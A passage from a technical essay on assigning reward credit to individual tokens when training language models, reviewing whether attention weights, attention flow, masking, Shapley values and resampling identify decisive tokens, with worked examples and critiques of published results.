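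The first result depends partly on the measure. Kendall's tau counts every pair of tokens equally, so in a long text it mostly reflects the order of tokens that hardly matter. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the large weights. This makes it more relevant to rewards, where the large shares matter most. On a set of film reviews where Jain and Wallace had found a tau of 0.37, the correlation was 0.80 with a similar network. But it was only 0.19 for recognizing paraphrases and 0.16 for one question-answering task.

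### Why shuffling can make no difference

Mohankumar and colleagues attribute the shuffling result to the similarity of the hidden states. If two states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), every weighted average of them is close to both, so the weights hardly matter. They measured the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all states in the text. The average was 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary recurrent networks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

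Mohankumar and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty for similar hidden states. Shuffling the attention weights changed these networks' predictions much more than it changed those of ordinary networks, and the weights agreed better with gradients on most datasets. The networks also attended less to punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11% of the tokens and got 28.6% of the attention from an ordinary network, but only 3.1% from one trained with the penalty. They suggest that ordinary hidden states may summarize the whole context instead of describing their own word.

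If the states are nearly interchangeable, the classifier would perform about equally well with different attention weights. A reward based on those weights would still vary widely from token to token.

### Erasing the attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter, regardless of which words those vectors describe. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

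Erasing the most attended item nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when their attention weights differed by 0.4. In networks that attend to sentences (usually ten or fewer per document), erasing the most attended sentence rarely changed the decision, possibly because several sentences contained the same evidence.

Serrano and Smith also erased items in order of estimated importance until the decision changed. Ordering items by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order. Ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often took even fewer. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed context into the vectors before applying attention, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. Serrano and Smith conclude that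 attention "noisily predicts" importance.

### Patterns that a trained network can produce

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. A review of 179 words gives the network 179 numbers to combine into a single prediction, so several combinations can be expected to give the same result.

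The simplest of several proposed tests fixes all the attention weights at the same value and retrains the network. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the learned weights contributed little to performance there. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test trains a second network, called an adversary, to match the original's predictions on all texts while attending differently. Such networks exist, but their attention patterns were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found by treating each text separately. To see whether the patterns were equally useful, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed them on a simple network that processes each word without its context.

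| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes notes (F1) | Anemia notes (F1) | Film-review sentences (F1) | Full film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

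The original weights helped on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets but just as good on the anemia notes. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that alternative patterns are harder to find when the network also trains on masked language modeling (predicting hidden words from their context).

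I think Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the replaced weights reveal little about what a trained network would do. But their defense is less useful for a reward method than for a person reading a heat map, because the reader can accept one explanation among several, while training has to use one particular set of shares. If two patterns explain the score equally well, but one gives "Sydney" a share of 0.8 and the other 0.1, the model gets very different feedback on its choice of city depending on which pattern is used.

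### Transformers can reach one output with many weights

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this ambiguity is built into transformers when the text is long enough. An attention head multiplies its weights by one value vector per token and adds up the results. Let $a$ be the row of weights from one position over $n$ tokens, and $T$ the matrix of value vectors after the head's output projection. The head's output is $aT$. Any change $\tilde a$ with

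$$\tilde a\,T=0,\qquad \sum_i\tilde a_i=0,\qquad a_i+\tilde a_i\ge 0$$

gives another valid set of weights with exactly the same output. The rank of $T$ is at most the head dimension $d_v$, so the first two conditions leave at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions of change. Softmax weights are all positive, so the third condition always allows a small step in any of them.

Suppose the head dimension is 1 and the tokens "capital", "Sydney" and the full stop have values 1, 2 and 3. The change (1, −2, 1) adds up to zero, and so does its product with the values, since 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Adding multiples of it to equal weights gives these patterns:

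| Weight on "capital" | Weight on "Sydney" | Weight on the full stop | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 2 |

The score would be the same in all three cases, but the share assigned to "Sydney" could range from a tenth to four fifths. With a head dimension of 128, common in current language models, a text of 500 tokens leaves at least 371 directions in which each head's attention weights can change without changing its output.

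Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too. A transformer computes its attention weights from queries and keys, vectors that determine how strongly one position attends to another. With the keys fixed, changing the query can produce only a family of patterns with as many dimensions as the query, so in a long text it can't produce most of the alternative weights. The proof shows that the head's output doesn't favor the actual weights over the alternatives, so neither does a training loss that depends only on that output. It doesn't show that the actual weights are arbitrary.

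Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. In the example, it is (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for all three patterns. Effective attention is unique, but its values no longer add up to one, and some can be negative in other cases. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing a token. In the second pattern, "Sydney" contributes 1.6 of the output of 2, yet its effective attention is lower than the full stop's.

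They compared the two kinds of attention in BERT, a 12-layer transformer in which every token can attend to every other. The two were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens (64 is BERT's head dimension). In longer texts, the correlation between them fell as length increased. A sharp peak of attention on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 was absent from the effective attention, so it had no effect on the heads' outputs. These are the last layers, which is where Attention Based Credit takes its weights from.

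### How much of a vector belongs to its own token

Even if the weights were unique, they would apply to the vectors at each position, and these also contain information about other tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing with gradients. The contribution of input token $i$ to the vector at position $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$c^{\ell}_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial h^{\ell}_j/\partial e_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial h^{\ell}_j/\partial e_k\rVert},$$

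where $e_i$ is the token's input embedding. The median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases.

In the earlier example, the full stop had an attention share of 0.40. If BERT's median held there, about 0.04 of the score would concern the full stop itself, and roughly 0.36 would concern words whose information had moved to it. The gradient covers the whole vector, so the proportion could be quite different for the part of it that affects the score.

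The mixing doesn't erase the word's identity. A linear map could still recover the right input token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. Most of the context mixed into each vector came from nearby words. Last-layer attention may therefore often point to roughly the right part of a text, even when it points to the wrong token.

### When the information has already arrived

In a recurrent classifier, attention is the only path from the hidden states to the prediction. But in a transformer reward model, the last layer adds its attention output to a vector computed by earlier layers. If the last token's vector already contains the information needed to determine the score before the last layer, that layer's attention weights can have almost no effect on the score.

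Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found this pattern in Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses between options. Each option consists of a marker token followed by a name and a description, and the network calculates the option's score from the marker's vector. They paired each name with another option's description. In a sample of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time.

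Blocking attention from the markers to their own names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2% and hardly affected accuracy on the original questions. Blocking it in windows that started after layer 19 had much less effect. Copying the vectors of the correctly placed names into layer 12 as the network processed the swapped version restored about 90% of the correct option's lead. Copying them into layer 24 restored none of it, because the markers already contained the information. From that layer on, attention to the names no longer affected the choice between name and description, however strong it was.

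Khan and colleagues also compared attention with the effect of these interventions. Intervening on groups of four layers tended to have a larger effect when the layers attended more to the names, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but there were only 13 groups and they overlapped. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation was 0.01. The head that attended most to the names put 74.8% of its attention weight on them, but disabling any single head changed the error rate by at most 8.8 points.

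This evidence comes from one small network with synthetic questions, and a reward model may use its last layer differently. Still, the last layer isn't necessarily the most relevant just because it is closest to the score.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. An attention sink is a position that gets a lot of this weight even though its value vector adds little to the output. In left-to-right language models, the first token of the input often becomes one. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, also gets a large share of the attention in the middle layers, but Brunner and colleagues found that this peak had no effect on the output.

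Attention Based Credit drops the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest. For a single head, this completely removes the effect of an attention sink in the prompt. If the first prompt token gets 0.90, "Sydney" 0.06 and the full stop 0.04, then "Sydney" gets 0.60 and the full stop 0.40 after rescaling. The rescaling also multiplies these small weights by ten, so minor differences between them determine how the whole score is divided.

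With several heads, the order of averaging and rescaling matters. Suppose one head puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token and 0.10 on "Sydney", while another puts all its weight on the full stop. Averaging first, as the method does, gives "Sydney" a share of 0.09 after rescaling. Rescaling each head first would give it 0.50. Averaging first seems more reasonable, since a head that puts most of its weight on an empty position adds little to the output. But it would understate the influence of "Sydney" if that is the one word that matters.

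Dropping the prompt and rescaling the remaining weights does not remove an attention sink inside the response. The peak in BERT's last layers suggests that punctuation and line breaks are the most likely sinks. If the full stop is a sink, dropping the prompt increases its share of the attention. To detect such a sink, a developer would have to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, or remove the position and recompute the score.

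### Learning how much each head should count

Attention can still be a good predictor of influence if one learns which heads to use. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced a method called AT2 that estimates how much each part of a prompt, or of a model's earlier reasoning, influenced the text it generated. It gives source $i$ the score

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_i^{(\ell,h)},$$

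where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention to that source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient. Before rescaling, Attention Based Credit amounts to fixing the coefficients at $1/H$ in the last layer and zero everywhere else.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed a random half of the sources from each one, 32 separate times. They fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources predicted how probable the original output was. Fitting takes about 64,000 passes through the model but is done only once. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single pass.

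They tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring sources and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. AT2 did about as well as methods that need dozens of removals for every new text, and better than gradients. A plain average over all heads did poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. When that model wrote that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, one useful head attended to the three distances in the source text, while the average was highest for a seemingly arbitrary word. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

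The same idea could work for a reward model. A developer would remove random parts of responses, record the change in the reward, and fit the coefficients to predict it. Since coefficients can be negative, two tokens in one response could get credit with opposite signs, which Attention Based Credit doesn't allow. The result would still measure only influence on the reward model and wouldn't show which token the generator should have chosen. The developer would also need to check it again as training changes the kind of text the generator writes.

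### Summing credit over all paths

AT2 learns to use attention to predict the effect of removing a source. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, instead try to follow the information through the tokens between the source and the output. Their method, VTRACE, applies to vision-language models, which write text about an image.

VTRACE first calculates the direct credit $W_{ij}$ that each later token $j$ gives each earlier token $i$. This isn't raw attention. It combines the weights with the value vectors and measures how well the information from $i$ matches the total change that attention makes at $j$, averaged over layers. After dividing $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$, VTRACE adds up the credit over all paths through intermediate tokens:

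$$R=\widehat W+\widehat W^2+\widehat W^3+\cdots=(I-\widehat W)^{-1}-I.$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because information only moves forward.

Suppose the full stop gives "Sydney" a credit of 1, and the last token of the text gives the full stop 0.5 and "Sydney" 0.1. The full stop then gets five times as much direct credit from the last token as "Sydney" does. But the path through the full stop adds 1 × 0.5 to the 0.1 for "Sydney", which brings its total to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the full stop.

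In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, credit moved much further back when they included all paths:

| Where a token's credit goes | Direct credit (%) | All paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The token immediately before it | 22 | 5 |
| Tokens more than 20 positions back | 42 | 75 |
| The image, for tokens of the answer | 0.7 | 8.5 |

Some of this shift is automatic, because distant tokens are connected by more paths. If every pair of tokens had the same direct credit $w$, the total credit between two tokens $k$ positions apart would be $w(1+w)^{k-1}$. With $w=0.01$, a token 100 positions back would get about 2.7 times as much total credit as the previous token.

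The removal tests are therefore better evidence. They rank the parts of the image and the question by credit, remove them in that order, and measure how quickly the original response becomes less probable. The average score, where lower is better, was 0.187 with all paths counted and 0.273 with direct credit only. In one example, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct credit and 2nd when all paths counted. These tests keep the generated text fixed, so they don't check the ranking of the response tokens, which a token reward would need.

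That ranking could still favor punctuation. VTRACE's final score multiplies the credit a token gets from the target by one plus the credit it gives to earlier tokens. In the example, "Sydney" scores 0.6, but the full stop scores 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1 because it passes on so much information.

Yuan and colleagues also tried the scores in GRPO training, with a weighting rule borrowed from FlowTracer, a related method. They multiplied the updates of the top 40% of response tokens by 1.5, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 63.99% to 65.27%. This rule also raises the average credit weight from 1 to 1.2, so without a run that gives the extra weight to random tokens, the gain can't be attributed to the ranking.

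### Last-layer attention as a reward

Last-layer, head-averaged attention is a defensible way to redistribute a reward if the method keeps the total fixed and leaves part of it at the end. The weights may do somewhat better than chance at finding the vectors that matter. Their most predictable error is putting too much weight on punctuation that follows the words it summarizes, but a reward placed there still counts toward those earlier words. Summing attention over paths could correct this error, but it could also move the reward to a position before the decisive token, where it would no longer count toward the choice of that token.

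Attention weights are a poor basis for assigning credit to tokens. A full stop with four times the attention weight of "Sydney" would get four times the update, even if its vector mattered only because it contained information about the city.

None of these studies tested a reward model, but a developer could test one in two steps. First, the developer would set the last layer's weight on one token to zero, rescale the others and recompute the score, as Serrano and Smith did with classifiers. If the score hardly changes for any token, the last layer is the wrong place to look for influence. Second, the developer would hide the token from the whole network and recompute the score. If the attention shares predict the score changes in the first step but not the second, they identify the positions the last layer uses but not the words the score depends on.

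## Experiments that change tokens and measure the outcome

The direct way to find a decisive choice is to change part of the text and measure the outcome. Researchers do this in three ways, each suited to a different question.

### Blocking, masking and resampling

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and goes on to describe the city. An experimenter can block the full stop, leaving it in the text but stopping later tokens from attending to its position. If the next sentence changes, later tokens were getting information from that position.

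The experimenter can also mask a token by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. This tests how much the result depends on the token being present.

Resampling means going back to a position, drawing a different token from the model and letting it continue from there. Of the three, only resampling measures $\Delta_t$, the effect of choosing one token over another. For example, blocking the full stop could have a large effect, because some models store information there about whether the sentence is true, but resampling it as a comma would leave the answer just as wrong.

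Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used both blocking and resampling on 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, then compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

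Here $A$ is the answer after $S$, and $A'$ is the answer after a replacement sentence $T$ with a different meaning. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions of answers differ. Unlike $\Delta_t$, it is never negative, so a sentence that makes a correct answer more likely can score as high as one that makes it less likely.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much each sentence affected each later sentence, once by resampling and once by blocking. The two sets of results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and blocking isolates direct effects, but it is still too weak for blocking to replace resampling.

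When the model was forced to answer early, after each sentence, calculations shifted its answer most, whereas plans and expressions of doubt mattered more with resampling. A calculation may be necessary for the answer without being a decisive choice, because the model would have done it anyway once it had settled on a plan.

### How FlowTracer traces attention to the answer

In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) use blocking to support FlowTracer, a method of assigning credit. FlowTracer looks for the tokens that connect the question to the answer through attention.

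Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$, averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers. FlowTracer first works backward from the answer. It sets $h=1$ at the answer tokens and computes, for every other token,

$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k).$$

This adds up the strength of all attention paths from token $i$ to the answer. The method then rescales each connection,

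$$W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)},$$

so that the connections leaving any token sum to one and paths that never reach the answer drop out. Finally, it divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens and passes it forward:

$$f(k)=\sum_{i<k}f(i)\,W'_{ik}.$$

For example, suppose a full stop and the word "so" each give half their attention to a single question token, and the answer gives 0.8 of its attention to the full stop and 0.2 to "so". Then $h$ is 0.8 for the full stop, 0.2 for "so" and 0.5 for the question token. The rescaled connections from the question are 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 to the full stop and 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2 to "so", which gives the full stop four times the flow of "so".

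FlowTracer ranks tokens by the flow that enters them plus the flow that leaves. The rescaling makes these two equal, so this is the same as ranking by $f$. The top-ranked tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names. Ordinary nouns and verbs tend to rank low.

### Blocking the high-flow tokens

To test whether these tokens matter, Dong and colleagues sampled 500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They cut off each of Qwen3-4B's solutions at a random point, blocked 20% of the tokens before the cut, and let the model write the rest again.

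| Tokens blocked | Answer changed (%) | Correctness reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 29.5 | 4.5 |
| Lowest flow | 14.9 | 0.5 |

Later tokens clearly depend more on the high-flow positions than on random ones. It is harder to say how much of each number comes from blocking, because the model sampled its new text at a temperature of 0.7. Some answers would have changed with nothing blocked, and the results don't include a baseline without blocking. The test also doesn't compare the high-flow positions with the tokens that get the most attention, so it can't show that tracing flow over many steps finds better tokens than attention alone.

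The two columns are also hard to reconcile. Each problem has one correct answer, so if an answer changes but its correctness doesn't, both answers must be wrong. If both rates use the same problems, this happened in 31% of the high-flow cases, so the model must have got at least 31% of them wrong before any blocking. That seems high for grade-school arithmetic, so some of the "changes" may be the same answer written differently.

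Blocking a fifth of the text can also impair the model generally. In one problem about a 120-page book, the original solution correctly concludes that the reader should read 42 pages the next day. With the high-flow tokens blocked, the model repeated earlier steps, wrote that the book's length "is not given", and answered 120. It seems to have lost access to most of what it had written, so this result is weak evidence about whether any single token was a good choice.

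### Places that carry information, or choices

In training, FlowTracer multiplies the GRPO advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow. Dong and colleagues compared this with giving the same extra weight to other tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with responses limited to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Tokens with extra weight | Qwen3-4B, 1K (%) | Qwen3-4B, 8K (%) | Qwen3-8B, 1K (%) | Qwen3-8B, 8K (%) |
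|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Highest attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Highest flow | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Random selection barely differs from GRPO, so the gain doesn't come from larger updates alone. On Qwen3-8B with the shorter limit, giving the extra weight to the 40% of tokens with the lowest flow reduced accuracy to 37.8%, so ranking tokens by flow seems to provide useful information.

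Some caution is needed with the Qwen3-4B baselines because their scores seem to include a copying error. A method that selects tokens by correlation has exactly the same five benchmark scores as random selection at the shorter limit, and the same five as entropy-based selection at the longer one. The tables also give only one score per setting, so they don't show how much scores vary across runs.

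The gain is also sensitive to how tokens are weighted. On Qwen3-4B, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 lowered average accuracy from 39.4% to 33.3%, well below GRPO. Weighting tokens in proportion to their flow lowered it to 28.7%, because a few tokens have most of the flow. FlowTracer can roughly rank tokens, but its flow values are poor credit weights.

Dong and colleagues then split the tokens into delimiters and content, and gave the extra weight to the 40% with the highest flow within one group at a time. Weighting only delimiters resulted in 38.8% and weighting only content tokens in 37.6%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO. Most of the improvement came from punctuation and line breaks.

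One explanation is that delimiters carry information about the preceding text, as earlier measurements of sentiment and truth suggest. That would be a poor reason to give them more credit, because the update for a full stop changes the prediction the model makes at the token before it. The model computes the full stop's own vector only after writing the full stop, and it learns what to store there mainly through the updates for later tokens. If the full stop matters only as a place to store information, giving it more credit trains the wrong prediction.

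The other explanation is that delimiters are choices worth reinforcing. Choosing a full stop over a comma ends a step instead of continuing it, which can affect what the model says next. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that such choices matter in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took GPT-3.5's answers on seven tasks, tried every sufficiently probable alternative at each token, and sampled several continuations from each alternative. They found tokens, including punctuation marks and spaces, where a different choice led to very different outcomes.

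*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives more concrete examples from GSM8K. The experiment weakened a direction in a Llama model's activations that favors common tokens, which changed some of the model's most probable next tokens. In one solution, the original model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and later left the birthday host out of the count. The altered model wrote "invited" instead and counted everyone. The paper presents its three cases as illustrations, and they don't show how often punctuation determines whether an answer is correct.

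Resampling could distinguish the two explanations, which blocking can't do because it never changes which token the model wrote. An experimenter would replace FlowTracer's high-flow delimiters with the model's second choice, let the model continue writing, and compare the effect with that of the same change at low-flow delimiters. A training run that gives extra weight to low-flow delimiters would also help show whether the benefit comes from crediting delimiters in general, whatever their flow.

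### Masking parts of a solution during training

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, use masking to set credit weights directly. Their method finds up to ten spans in a solution, such as equations and sentences, and replaces each in turn with padding tokens. It then measures the change in the log-probability of the final answer $a$:

$$D(s)=\log P_\theta(a\mid x,r_{-s})-\log P_\theta(a\mid x,r),$$

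where $r$ is the reasoning and $r_{-s}$ is the reasoning with span $s$ masked. The larger the drop, the more important the span. The method rescales importance within each solution to weights between 0.5 and 4, gives the answer a weight of 1.5, and leaves tokens outside the spans at 1.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, with three random seeds for each setting. Their baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, like GRPO, gives every token of an answer the same credit.

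| Credit weights | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured importance | 84.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Uniform (DAPO) | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| Random | 82.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| Inverted importance | 81.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The gain over uniform credit is about one point, and at the end of training it is statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B. Inverted weights do worst on all three models, which suggests that the placement of the weights matters. But this doesn't establish that masking measures the right thing. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common in the most important spans as in the least important ones, and longer spans scored higher. A rule that favored long equations might have worked as well, but Khandoga and colleagues did not test one.

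The method gave no consistent benefit on a coding benchmark, where its best result was 53.7% and the baseline's was 54.2%. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program depends on many parts at once, while a mathematics solution leads to a single answer. In addition, their rules for finding spans pick out arithmetic, not loops or function calls.

A general objection to masking is that the altered text is unlike any text the model was trained on. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that padding never appears in the middle of a text during pretraining. One of their examples suggests that this matters. In a problem about dishes containing mango, one sentence proposes to break the problem down step by step and contains nothing needed for the answer. Masking it had an effect of 387, more than twice the 172 for the total number of dishes.

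The size of these effects is also puzzling. Masking one step header raised the log-probability of an answer by 633. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so the original value must have been −633 or lower, which is implausible when the answer is a short number. The measure may cover more text than the answer or use a different scale.

The mango problem also shows how redundancy hides the importance of a step. The equation that gives the final result, 28, has the smallest effect, at 102. Khandoga and colleagues say that the last subtraction is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. But the next sentence repeats that Oliver can eat 28 dishes, so the model can still find the answer when the equation is masked. Masking only the repetition has the same problem, because the equation remains.

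### Removing parts in every combination

SCAR handles redundancy by removing phrases in combination. Cao and colleagues developed it as an alternative to Attention Based Credit. They object to that method because researchers dispute whether attention can explain a prediction, much of the computation happens before the last layer, and attention weights can't be negative. The evidence in earlier sections supports all three objections.

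If $\mathcal P$ is the set of $N$ phrases and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a text containing only the phrases in $S$, the Shapley value of phrase $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

In the earlier example, an answer names Canberra twice, and one mention is enough for a score of 1. Whichever mention is added first raises the score from 0 to 1. Each mention comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

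An exact calculation requires a score for every subset of phrases, or about a million scores for 20 phrases. Cao and colleagues use an approximation, the Owen value, which arranges the phrases in nested groups and mostly adds or removes other groups as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of phrases. They also use larger units for longer texts, ranging from single tokens to grammatical phrases to whole sentences. They assign each unit's reward to its last token.

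For summaries of 53 tokens, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when the units were single tokens and 7 when they were phrases, and the reward rose about equally in both runs. When another language model compared the outputs, SCAR beat Attention Based Credit 60.3% of the time on summaries and 54.9% of the time on following instructions.

SCAR still scores unnatural text, because it leaves blanks where phrases are missing. Cao and colleagues note that the gaps would ideally be filled with samples from the generator, which would make the method more like resampling. SCAR also needs a reward model that can judge incomplete texts, because a checker that looks only for a final answer gives every text without one the same score.

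### Telling a model where its errors are

Knowing where an error is can also help a model revise its work. Min and colleagues tested this with TokenHD, their framework for training detectors of wrong tokens. They gave GPT-4o-mini its own failed solutions to MATH-500 problems, told it the solutions were wrong, and allowed up to three attempts to correct each one. In some versions of the test, they also marked suspected errors.

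| Marks in the failed solution | Corrected on the first attempt (%) | Corrected within three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 16.9 |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Suspect tokens | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| True error spans | 14.4 | 20.3 |

After three attempts, TokenHD's marks were almost as useful as the true ones, but even the true ones added only 3.4 points. Precision mattered more on the first attempt, where marking tokens achieved about half of the possible gain and marking paragraphs achieved almost none of it. (The "true" spans are labels from GPT-5 and o3.)

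This is only indirect evidence about decisive choices, because the model rewrites the whole solution and may change much more than the marked text. Min and colleagues also did not test marks in the wrong places. Those marks might help too, by prompting the model to check its work.

Another of their tests suggests that the detector's score for a token depends partly on the rest of the text. They used the scores to choose the best of ten solutions. Ranking each solution by its *least* suspicious token gave 35.2% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for averaging over all tokens. Nearly every long solution, right or wrong, contains some harmless tokens, so the scores at those tokens probably wouldn't help to identify the correct solution unless they also reflected the surrounding text. Length could explain part of this result, since a longer solution has more chances to contain a token with a very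 low score.

### Changing the prompt instead of the text

Some methods get a signal with less compute by keeping the solution fixed and changing what the model is told about it. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested whether this signal shows which tokens deserve credit. They measured how each token's probability changed when they told the model in the prompt that the solution was correct and brilliant, and again when they told it the solution was wrong and terrible. If the changes reflected credit, a token's probability should rise under one prompt and fall under the other. But among the tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction.

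The largest changes were at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while numbers and operators hardly changed. He and colleagues conclude that the signal measures sensitivity to the prompt rather than contribution to the answer. They then used it to reduce credit at sensitive tokens, which beat GRPO by an average of 4.7 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 on Qwen3-4B across five benchmarks. Modestly increasing credit at the same tokens also beat GRPO, though by less, so the gains don't show whether those tokens should get more credit or less.

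He et al. describe words like "Wait" as easy to substitute, but did not resample them. Bogdan et al. found that sentences in which a model reconsiders its work, which often begin with "Wait", had some of the largest effects on the answer. A word that is only stylistic in one place can mark a change of plan elsewhere.

*CoRT* compares the probability of each token with and without the grading criteria in the prompt, and turns the differences into credit weights. It improved on GRPO by an average of 4.4 points. This gain supports using the method in training, but can't show that the tokens most sensitive to the criteria are the decisive ones.

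### What resampling costs

Resampling avoids unnatural text because the model writes the replacement itself, but it still has a form of the redundancy problem. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that when an experimenter removes a sentence, a reasoning model often states the same idea later. The paper therefore counts how many interventions it takes to keep the idea from returning, and measures the idea's importance when it is missing from the whole solution.

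This better measures how much the idea matters, but not necessarily how much credit the original sentence should get. If the model would have generated the same idea two sentences later, stating it in the original sentence changed little, and a single resampling correctly gives that sentence a small effect.

The amount of computation is the more serious obstacle. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence means 14,400 continuations per solution, or roughly 30 million tokens if about half of the solution remains on average. Resampling at every token would take nearly 900 million tokens, and doubling the length of the solution would quadruple that. Masking only requires scoring existing text, but Khandoga and colleagues still report that it increased training time by 32% to 74%, with at most ten spans per solution.

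If the model succeeds about half the time, the difference between two success rates, each estimated from 100 continuations, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Most tokens in a long solution probably have much smaller effects. Resampling is therefore more practical as a check on a method that needs less compute than as a source of rewards during training. A developer could compare the effects at the positions that the method gives the most credit with the effects at random positions in the same solutions, and average over many solutions to reduce the noise.

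## Training runs with random, shuffled and uniform credit

A new credit method may beat GRPO for reasons other than where it places credit. For example, it may make larger updates, drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model, or move rewards closer to the tokens they affect. To isolate the effect of placement, an experimenter has to train a second model the same way and change only where the credit goes.

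### What each control removes

A uniform control gives every part of an output the same credit. If the method uses credit weights, this control is ordinary GRPO run in the new method's training setup. If the method redistributes a reward, the control splits the total equally among the parts, which differs from giving it all at the end.

A random control tests whether uneven credit helps by itself, using new weights drawn with the same average and variance as the originals. A shuffled control is stricter because it keeps each output's exact values, including any very large ones.

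A method should beat both uniform and shuffled credit. Random placement adds noise, as in the two-token example, so a method could beat its shuffled version just by avoiding that noise. For instance, weights that depend only on position don't vary from text to text, but shuffling makes them vary.

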